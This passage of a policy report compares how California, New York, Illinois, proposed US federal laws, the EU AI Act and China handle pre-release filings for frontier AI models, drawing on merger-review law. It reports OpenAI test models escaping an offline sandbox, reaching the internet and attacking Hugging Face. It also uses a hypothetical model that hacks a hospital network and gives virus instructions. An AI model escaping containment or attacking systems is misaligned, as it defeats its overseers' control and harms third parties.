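Of the three laws, only SB 53 has a record, and little public evidence shows how well developers have complied with it. In February 2026 its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* reports that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, had not yet released its official reporting system and was instead listing contact details for developers on its website.

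Companies' published frameworks are weak evidence that the law changed their behaviour. The New York legislature acknowledged in its Act's findings that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. One reason it gives is that the laws hold developers to their safety commitments. That fairly describes what SB 53 added, but the commitments remain voluntary in practice unless someone enforces them.

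No fine under SB 53 has been widely reported. California's most prominent action against a frontier developer in 2026 began after OpenAI models under test escaped an offline environment in July, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. At least one of the models had not been released, so a transparency report due at release would have come too late. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for more information around the start of October.

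Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and no court has decided the case yet.

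The older laws may also be more useful to the state. A court can order a company to end a public nuisance, whereas the penalty for a large developer's reporting failures under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The attack also shows how narrow the duty to report incidents is. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack on another company's computers that injures nobody has to qualify in some other way, such as the model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Developers and officials could reasonably disagree about whether this attack qualifies.

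*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, calls SB 53 a critical first step. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check their claims. The report says California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Verification depends on both, so the state's ability to check companies' claims is so far less developed than its system for disclosing them. Cuéllar, one of the report's authors, has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. The law covers both companies.

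Carnegie defends SB 53 on the grounds that it produces evidence for later laws, and Hadfield and McKernon make the same argument for registries. A law can succeed at this without changing any model's release.

### The four tests applied

| | New York, from 2027 | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the authority refuse the filing? | No express power to refuse, but the office decides what the form must contain | There is no registration to refuse | The statement covers the company, and no official approves models |
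| Must the developer wait? | No, the report on a model can appear on release day | No, the report can appear on release day | No, and reports on models start only in 2028 |
| Does anyone competent read it? | A new office, with help from the Binghamton centre | Anyone can read the transparency reports, and the state is still building its capacity to evaluate models | From 2028 an outside auditor checks whether the company followed its framework |
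| What does ignoring it cost? | $1,000 a day for a missing statement, and up to $1 million, then $3 million, per violation | Up to $1 million per violation | A civil case by the Attorney General |

New York does best on the first question because of its rulemaking power, and Illinois has the firmest answer to the third. None of the three states makes a developer wait before releasing a model. A developer could hardly avoid one of these laws by leaving the state, since each law applies to models that people in the state can use. The federal government may try to override all three laws.

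The offices that read these reports will also receive more of them. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unless its staff grows as fast as its workload, an office that can study every report in its first year may only be able to check later ones for missing sections.

Suppose a biologist at Binghamton reads the report on Heron an hour after release and sees the danger. She can alert DIGIT, which can alert the Attorney General. The Attorney General can then look for a false statement or a broken commitment. If Northfield reported its results honestly and its framework allowed the release, the Attorney General will find neither, and Heron will stay on sale.

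## Can a filing that starts a clock stop a release?

A filing requirement can delay a product's release even if no official has to approve the release. American merger law has worked this way since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. If an agency demands more documents in that time, the companies usually have to wait another 30 days after handing them over. After the wait, the merger can go ahead unless an agency persuades a federal judge to stop it.

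The agencies could sue over harmful mergers long before 1976, but they often found out too late. Thomas Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* recounts that rivals merged quietly and hoped their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed. Senator Philip Hart complained in 1975 that officials had to learn about mergers from newspapers and the trade press. The problem is worse for AI because a court can sometimes split a merged company, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has let the public download it.

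### What happened when small mergers stopped filing

Congress later changed which mergers had to be reported but not which were illegal, so the change can be used to test the effect of notification. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, amendments that took effect in 2001 raised the minimum reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million. A $30 million merger that harmed competition was as unlawful in 2002 as in 2000, but the companies no longer had to report it in advance.

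*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in newly exempt mergers with the change over the same period in larger mergers that companies still had to report. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes almost all of the rise to companies taking advantage of the lighter scrutiny.

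This is good evidence that notification deterred some mergers, but it does not show that the extra mergers did any harm. Stapp (2019) made this objection in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* later found that buyers and their competitors both earned higher abnormal stock returns when a merger was below the threshold than when it was reported. Competitors should gain if a merger weakens competition, whereas a merger that only made the buyer more efficient would normally hurt them. However, share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

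Wollmann's work on dialysis clinics measures the harm more directly. Patients need treatment several times a week and choose clinics close to home, so a local market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. If one buys the other, patients have no alternative, yet the purchase is far too small to require reporting. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only about half of these changes. The FTC prevented around 300 of the 4,000 changes by filing complaints and negotiating the sale of clinics to other owners.

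The FTC forced a sale in up to about 90% of reported purchases that would have left a local market highly concentrated, but almost never in exempt purchases, even when the buyer gained a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share hospitalized rose 4 points from 64%.

Wollmann also estimated what would have happened if companies had reported every purchase. He puts the benefit at about $2.1 billion, mostly from longer lives, and the cost to the government at $10 million. His model assumes the FTC would have been as strict with small purchases as it was with large ones, and the figures leave out the companies' own filing costs. Even with fairly large errors in these estimates, the benefit would still exceed the cost. The cost is low partly because companies would not have proposed most of the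 harmful purchases if they had expected the FTC to see them.

The agencies rarely stop a merger outright. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) explains that companies restructure most challenged mergers rather than abandon them. An AI developer might similarly remove a dangerous function from a model before releasing it, or release it only to selected customers. A filing rule that regularly led to such changes would be a meaningful gate even if officials never blocked a model.

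### What the merger agencies have that an AI office lacks

An official who finds a problem with a merger during the 30 days can cite a 1914 law against mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Because companies know this law, they redesign or drop mergers they expect a court to block. But no federal statute forbids a developer to release a model above some level of danger. An official who spent 30 days reviewing the file on Heron, Northfield's imaginary model, could conclude that it was dangerous and still find no law that its release would break.

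Merger officials also have a quick way to sort the files. They measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. If companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the total rises by 2*ab*. In a market of ten equal companies, a merger of two raises it by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. In a market of three equal companies, the rise is about 2,200. The dialysis study treats a rise of more than about 500 as large. Officials can use the formula to identify within minutes which files deserve a specialist's time, though it does not decide a case. Nobody has a comparable formula for turning Heron's 31 successful attempts out of 40 into an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

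If New York's new AI office adds questions about models to its ownership form, it could face a lawsuit like the one over federal merger forms. Under President Biden, the FTC expanded the information that merging companies must supply. About a year later, a federal district court in Texas threw out the new rule. The FTC under President Trump appealed, but the case shows that companies will sue over a longer form even when the agency's power to require one is half a century old.

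### From compulsory reports to a voluntary review

For a little over a year, the federal government required frontier developers to file reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers training the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, protection against theft and safety test results. The order set no waiting period and gave officials no power to refuse a model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

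Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is voluntary, but it offers the government access to the product, which neither a merger filing nor Biden's reports did. Officials who can run a model do not have to trust the developer's account of its tests. But the 30 days cap the government's access, and the company can offer less.

The White House order also covers a narrower danger than most state and federal proposals. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify based on their "advanced cyber capabilities". Heron could give excellent instructions for growing a biological virus and still fall outside the framework if its cyber capabilities were mediocre.

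Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House confirmed this but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but was not made public. Reports differ on how much the companies knew. Constantin writes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor reported on 4 August, the day of a White House briefing, that they had not yet seen the details. Both could be right if the final version differed from the draft.

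Semafor adds that the framework was expected to resemble evaluations the government was already running. If so, it may have changed little for developers that already cooperated. A company that was not briefed would have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read it.

Outsiders still cannot tell whether the review delayed or changed OpenAI's Astra. Wollmann could study the merger rule because he could match records of the FTC's complaints and forced sales with the owners of individual clinics. A researcher studying AI review would need similar records of when each model entered review, what officials asked for, and what the developer changed. The government could publish these facts some months after each release without revealing the tests.

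Developers have practical reasons to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note that a company that stays out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources early or becoming a trusted partner. They advise developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans and to consider which staff need security clearances. A developer that planned well could run the review alongside its own final tests and lose little or no time.

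### Who has to act before the deadline

Several proposals in Congress would make some of this compulsory. All are presented as ways to stop dangerous models, but they differ in what happens when officials are slow.

| Proposal | Must the developer wait? | Who could stop a release? | What if officials do nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | No | Nobody, under the order itself | Release goes ahead |
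| American AI Security Act | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | The NSA, through recommendations the developer generally has to follow | Release may go ahead after the deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | No | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Release goes ahead, and any existing order lapses |
| Anthropic's draft | No waiting period reported | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release goes ahead |
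| Senate draft | Not public | The government, though the company could go to court | Not public |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a merger-style clock. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to supply information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for serious cyber capabilities and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so it would examine Heron's instructions for growing a virus.

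The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. This requirement is stronger than merger law, because the NSA could impose conditions without first convincing a judge. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model. Before 2016, chemical companies could likewise go ahead if the Environmental Protection Agency let its 90 days run out. The EPA usually misses its deadlines. If the NSA did no better, most models would reach the public before it had finished examining them.

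A deadline of this kind also puts pressure on the reviewers. An NSA team running out of time could let the model through, or it could issue broad recommendations on the last day to keep control over its release. The bill could reduce both temptations by starting the clock only once the developer has supplied everything required, and by making the agency explain each recommendation.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require a filing but no waiting period. Its registration clause closely follows New York's and asks for the same information about owners and contacts, but it raises the fine from $1,000 to $10,000 a day. A developer would publish its report on a new model before or at release, as in California.

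The new element is an outside assessor. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company controlled catastrophic risks well enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh them. This requires a substantive judgment, while the Illinois audit only checks a company against its own promises. But the assessor would judge the company on a schedule, and nobody would have to decide whether a particular model was fit for release. Third Way makes the same criticism.

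The developer would pay its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. The bill's main safeguard is the licence, which the department would have to revoke if models the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the assessor had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. Lawsuits would add little pressure, since the bill protects licensed assessors from claims over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

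Anthropic's draft also relies on paid outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. Reuters, citing Politico, reports that their pay could not depend on their findings. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". That describes the aim fairly, but the department would still have to prove its case to a judge under the high threshold Anthropic has proposed.

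The Senate draft is the hardest to classify. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Such a duty could give officials the legal ground they now lack. As of September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts.

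### A problem discovered on day 25

Suppose Northfield submits Heron on day 0 and plans to release it as soon as the law allows. On day 25, a tester watches Heron break into a copy of a hospital's computer network and lock the staff out. The tester thinks Heron could do the same to hundreds of real hospitals.

Under the June order, the tester can warn Northfield and ask it to wait. Northfield may well agree, since few companies want to be responsible for locking nurses out of patient records. If it refuses, it can give Heron to its partners on day 30 or sooner, and release it to everyone afterwards. Officials would then need another power, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic in June.

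Under the American AI Security Act, Heron would still be unreleased. The NSA would have five days left to review it and could extend the review to day 60. If the NSA recommended on day 50 that Northfield block certain hacking requests, Northfield would generally have to do so before deployment. But if the agency was still deciding on a remedy on day 60, Northfield could release Heron unchanged, so this default helps developers most when a model's problem is hardest to understand.

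Under the FRONTIER Act, customers could have been using Heron for 25 days by then. If Northfield's assessor concluded that the danger was imminent, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by day 28. The Secretary could serve a provisional order on day 30, effective immediately. Northfield would have until day 40 to ask for a hearing, and if it waited until then, the Secretary would have until day 70 to decide. The provisional order would lapse by day 75 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order issued on day 70 would last until day 160, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

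The Secretary could also act without waiting for an assessor, and could suspend a model before its release. Large developers would send the department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, so officials might hear of Heron early. But if one summary arrived in January and the next in April, Northfield could train, test and release the model in between.

Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who finished assessing Heron on day 25 and found an imminent risk would have until day 28 to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to prepare a case. Northfield's lawyers would argue that a break-in on a test network did not make $1 billion of damage foreseeable and imminent. Heron could stay on sale until the judge decided.

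A merger official in the same position would demand more documents on day 25, and the companies could not complete their merger while gathering them. This is the most useful part of merger law for AI legislators to copy. It gives officials more time when they find a reason to worry, and lets other cases through after 30 days. The companies also keep some control, because the remaining wait begins when they answer. The single 30-day extension in the American AI Security Act is weaker because it expires even if the developer hasn't answered.

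### Would federal law replace the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing new substantive duties for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports. As written, it would also cover state rules that make registration a condition of release, if those rules concern such risks. The Act would probably override the central parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, though a state could argue that duties already in force are not "new".

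In exchange, state attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports on incidents and could sue developers for breaking federal rules. States would also keep laws that apply to everyone, such as the public nuisance law California is using against OpenAI. None of the three laws makes a developer wait, so states would lose no existing waiting period, but they could not add one later. Stan reports that the Senate draft would override state laws too.

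Whether any of this becomes law is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. In November, the original bill had 11 co-sponsors and the American AI Security Act was before two House committees.

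The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, when unpassed bills must be reintroduced. The Senate draft was largely the work of Republican leaders who will then be in the minority. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for safety rules but expects divided government to affect what passes and when. The firm also lists stricter proposals, including a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

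President Trump is the main obstacle to a compulsory waiting period. In September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed their calls and described the claim that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". A bill imposing one would need his signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

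### Should the review be compulsory?

Rep. Josh Gottheimer argues that review should be compulsory because a dangerous company can skip a voluntary one. When Trump signed the June order, his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) called it a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". Gottheimer also argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

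Third Way argues that the White House already has a veto over AI releases, because it can use export controls as it did against Anthropic's Fable 5. On this view, Congress can only decide whether officials use the veto under published rules. Third Way points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such restriction, and that the government did not explain why it later lifted the controls on Fable 5 or what changes had made the model safe. This is a good reason to write rules, but it supports a compulsory review of every frontier model only if the law also stops officials from bypassing the review.

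The most common objection is delay. Developers release frontier models every few months, so a 60-day review could take up a large part of a model's useful life. It would also delay corrections if officials counted them as substantial modifications. Third Way, which favours vetting, concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A fixed deadline followed by automatic permission would limit the delay, but it would let unreviewed models through whenever reviewers missed the deadline. Congress could instead fund enough reviewers to meet it. Third Way wants at least $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, more than six times its present budget. That is small compared with the $10 billion in AI spending over three years that would make a developer "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

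Secrecy is harder to judge because it is useful. Companies could structure mergers to fall just below the $50 million threshold because it was public, and AI developers could likewise keep models just below a public limit on compute or test scores. They cannot easily do this with a classified threshold, although the June order lets them ask whether a model under development has crossed it. Attackers could also learn from published tests which abilities worry the government. But secrecy makes it hard for developers to prepare and for outsiders to tell weak reviews from good ones. The government can keep the tests classified and still publish how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how many developers made changes.

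Critics also worry about how officials would use the power. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, has this concern about the voluntary commitment that leading AI companies made with the White House in September. It welcomes the promises of internal controls and outside audits, but complains that the document defines the companies' duties but not the government's powers. A company that broke a promise might face an FTC lawsuit or an export restriction that amounted to a ban, and could not tell from the text which to expect.

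The FRONTIER Act would address part of this complaint. It would make its emergency procedure the only lawful way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not then cite such a risk to justify another action like the one against Fable 5, though they might claim a different reason, such as espionage. A final order would need written findings, and the government would have to publish it, with redactions where necessary.

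The provisional order has weaker safeguards. The Secretary could issue one on a preliminary judgment, without the agreement of the department's AI security chief, and a court could not normally review it until a final order followed. The Secretary would have to tell Congress within three days but would not have to tell the public. An administration that disliked a developer could therefore take its newest model off the market for up to 45 days without publishing a reason. Anthropic's draft avoids this by sending every case to a judge first, but in a real emergency the model would stay in use during the court proceedings.

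## What does the European Union do with the files it receives before release?

Under the European Union's AI Act, as under the American state laws, developers file documents and then decide for themselves whether to release a model. But European officials, unlike state officials, can respond to what they read by demanding changes to the model or its removal from the market, even if the developer reported everything honestly.

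Developers file with the AI Office, a department of the EU's executive, the European Commission. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

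### Notification of a large model

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The European Commission uses the term for dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Under the Commission's text of *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.

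Most developers should know early that a model will meet the European threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, notes that they allocate computing power before training starts. The cluster of 50,000 chips that would need 23 days to reach the American threshold would pass the European one on its third day. The Commission may therefore hear of a model weeks or months before customers can use it. But the notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold, and at that stage the developer may not know what the model can do.

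A developer may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject the argument if the evidence is too weak, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision and does not require the developer to wait for it before releasing the model. Presumably the model stays under the stricter rules in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification, and it must keep a public list of systemic-risk models.

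### The Model Report

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from hackers and thieves. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. Signatories adopt a safety framework for the whole company and write a Model Report on each model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires each report to contain:

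- a description of the model, its training and its expected uses;
- a detailed justification of why its risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- all test results that bear on those risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards in place and the limits of the safety measures;
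- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason for not using one;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months;
- any wider change in risk, such as a new technique that makes capable models cheaper to train.

The American transparency reports can summarise most of this, while the AI Office receives the full text, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The samples would be especially useful to a specialist. Heron, Northfield's imaginary model, gave usable virus instructions in 31 of 40 attempts, so if five of those attempts were sampled at random, the chance that none would contain usable instructions is about 1 in 5,000. If Heron had succeeded only twice, five samples would miss both about 76% of the time. The AI Office may ask for more samples, which matters most when dangerous answers are rare.

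The deadlines are less demanding than the contents.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it | What officials have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of the developer crossing the threshold or learning that it will | Judge any claim that the model is an exception |
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company's final sign-off, which must come at least two weeks before release | Nothing |
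| Model Report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later | Nothing, unless the developer wants extra time |
| Technical documentation | When they ask for it | Nothing |

Developers must keep their technical documentation up to date, but under the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), they give it to the AI Office only on request.

A developer can use the 15 extra days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must first send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model and any wider changes in risk, but it can send the section with the detailed test results later. Customers could therefore use Heron for about three weeks before officials saw those results. If Northfield later made a deliberate change to Heron that undermined its safety case, it would have to finish a new assessment before releasing the change, but could send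 the updated report up to five business days after signing it off.

Neither Article 52 nor the Code's rules on Model Reports requires the Commission to respond before release. A lack of response does not count as approval or refusal, so a developer would have little basis for claiming that officials had accepted its safety case. The closest thing to a waiting period is the two weeks between signing off a framework and releasing a model. This could delay a newcomer, but an established developer already has a framework.

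### Who decides whether the risk is acceptable?

The Code forbids a signatory to release a model with unacceptable risks, but the signatory makes that judgment itself. The signatory defines measurable levels of risk, explains which are acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. This closely resembles New York's law, under which a company also mostly writes the limits it has to obey.

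But the Code gives officials more grounds to object. A signatory's framework must be "state-of-the-art", and the company must justify its limits. If Northfield set its limit at 39 successes in 40 attempts, New York might not object as long as Northfield kept to it, but the AI Office could argue that no careful developer would accept such a limit.

Developers that have not signed the Code must still comply with the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways. According to CSET, signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code is following the law. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still act against a signatory that filed every document on time.

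### What officials can do after reading the file

The Commission can first request the developer's documents or any other information it needs to check compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* adds that the office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, the office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model or its source code, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 92*.

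*Article 93* then allows the European Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and withdrawal does not mention an evaluation, so the Commission could perhaps act faster under that clause if it could show that the step was necessary and appropriate. The developer can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding.

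A company that ignores one of these requests risks a fine. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The imaginary company with $65 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.95 billion, compared with about $34 million in New York for ignoring the whole RAISE Act for a year. A start-up with hardly any revenue could still owe €15 million. A company has a right to respond before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

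These powers would change the outcome for Heron. In New York, the Attorney General could have no case against Northfield if its report was honest and its framework permissive. The EU's Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as disclose them, so the same report could give the Commission grounds to act. A specialist who read about the 31 successes could recommend an evaluation, and the Commission could then ask Northfield to block the virus instructions or take Heron off the market.

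Officials could also use the report after release. Suppose Northfield justified the release by citing a filter that no tester had bypassed, and listed a successful bypass as a reason to reconsider. If a researcher then published a bypass, Northfield would have to update its report, and the Commission could hold the company to its own reasoning. Clinical trial registration works similarly, but readers of a trial register can compare the registered plan with the reported results themselves. Model Reports are confidential, and developers publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

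Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but the clause appears alongside the penalty for ignoring a formal request. A developer might therefore argue that it does not cover a false report submitted under a voluntary code. The Commission could avoid this argument by formally requesting the same information under Article 91.

It is also uncertain whether the Commission could use Article 93 to stop a first release. The power to restrict a model's availability might cover a planned launch. However, a developer could argue that its model was still outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). In practice, officials would often lack the evidence to try, because the Model Report isn't due until launch day.

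### The first months of enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab48. Meta refused to sign, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The Code's detailed reporting rules therefore cover several leading developers, but the Commission has to check Meta's compliance by other means.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests for information covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of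 the most advanced models.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some of their models may still have been in the transition period. Even so, a year after the duties began, a sizeable group of developers had not published a document that requires no dangerous-capability tests. The Commission could not fine anyone during that year, so the figure is a better measure of compliance without penalties than of compliance under the present rules.

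Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the regulator, reports that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that elsewhere in the Act, a company may lawfully ignore a simple request. But for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. Mondaq describes such requests as preliminary to formal proceedings, and they do not establish that any recipient broke the law.

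The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit responsible at 36 staff. Dagens PS estimates that about 35 of the office's roughly 145 people supervise the most powerful models, and reports that the task will probably require more than 150. Recruitment is slow, largely because the AI industry pays more than the EU. AP reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people. The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The unit does not have to decide on every model, so it has no backlog comparable to that of the American chemicals programme. If it falls behind, the models stay on sale while the reports wait to be read.

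Outsiders can't easily tell whether the AI Office has changed or delayed a release, because a developer that added a safeguard after talking privately with officials would not have to publish their questions. The clearest interruption of a frontier model in 2026 came from the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June rather than from the EU.

European officials have also had to ask for access to advanced cyber models. OpenAI offered the EU access to its model, while a Commission spokesperson said four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Threatening to remove a model from the European market puts much less pressure on a developer that has not yet decided to let Europeans use it.

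### The database of high-risk systems

The Act also creates an EU database for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for sensitive tasks such as choosing job applicants. This database is separate from the list of systemic-risk models. The National Law Review reports that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 in some cases and 2 August 2028 in others.

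Missing paperwork can have more direct consequences here than for a frontier model, whose developer faces no automatic ban for sending its Model Report late. Under *Article 83*, if a provider persistently fails to register a system that belongs in the database, the national authority must restrict or ban its sale, or make sure the provider withdraws it. A company selling software that sorts job applications could lose its market over a missing entry, but it can fix the problem by completing the entry, without changing how the software treats applicants.

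## Has China's filing system become an approval system?

Chinese officials test new chatbots before the public can use them, and a company that does not satisfy them must keep its product offline. The law calls this a filing, but in practice it has worked as an approval for new AI services offered to the public. A lighter procedure for applications built on existing models has become fairly routine. Officials mainly test what a model says, especially about Chinese politics. The published tests barely cover the catastrophic risks that American and European laws address.

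### Filing and licensing in Chinese law

Chinese law distinguishes a licence (*xuke*) from a filing (*bei'an*, literally "putting on record"). Under the Administrative Licensing Law of 2003, a licence is permission for a particular activity, which an authority grants after examining an application. A filing is notice of an activity, given so that the authority can supervise it.

A Chinese ministry cannot create a new licence through its own rules. That normally takes a law or regulation from a higher body, such as the national legislature or the State Council, China's central government. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in 2023. Because the Measures are ministry rules, they could require a filing but not openly create a licence.

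When someone applies for a formal licence, the authority normally has to decide within 20 working days, though it can extend this by ten. If it refuses, it has to give written reasons and explain how to appeal. When officials treat a company's filing as a licence application, the company faces the same obstacle without these protections.

As written, the filing rules require officials to check only that a file is complete. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the Interim Measures adopt for generative AI, officials have 30 working days to accept a complete file and issue a number. If documents are missing, they reject the file and must tell the company why. The procedure has no provision for withholding a number because officials dislike the product.

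### Three layers of filing

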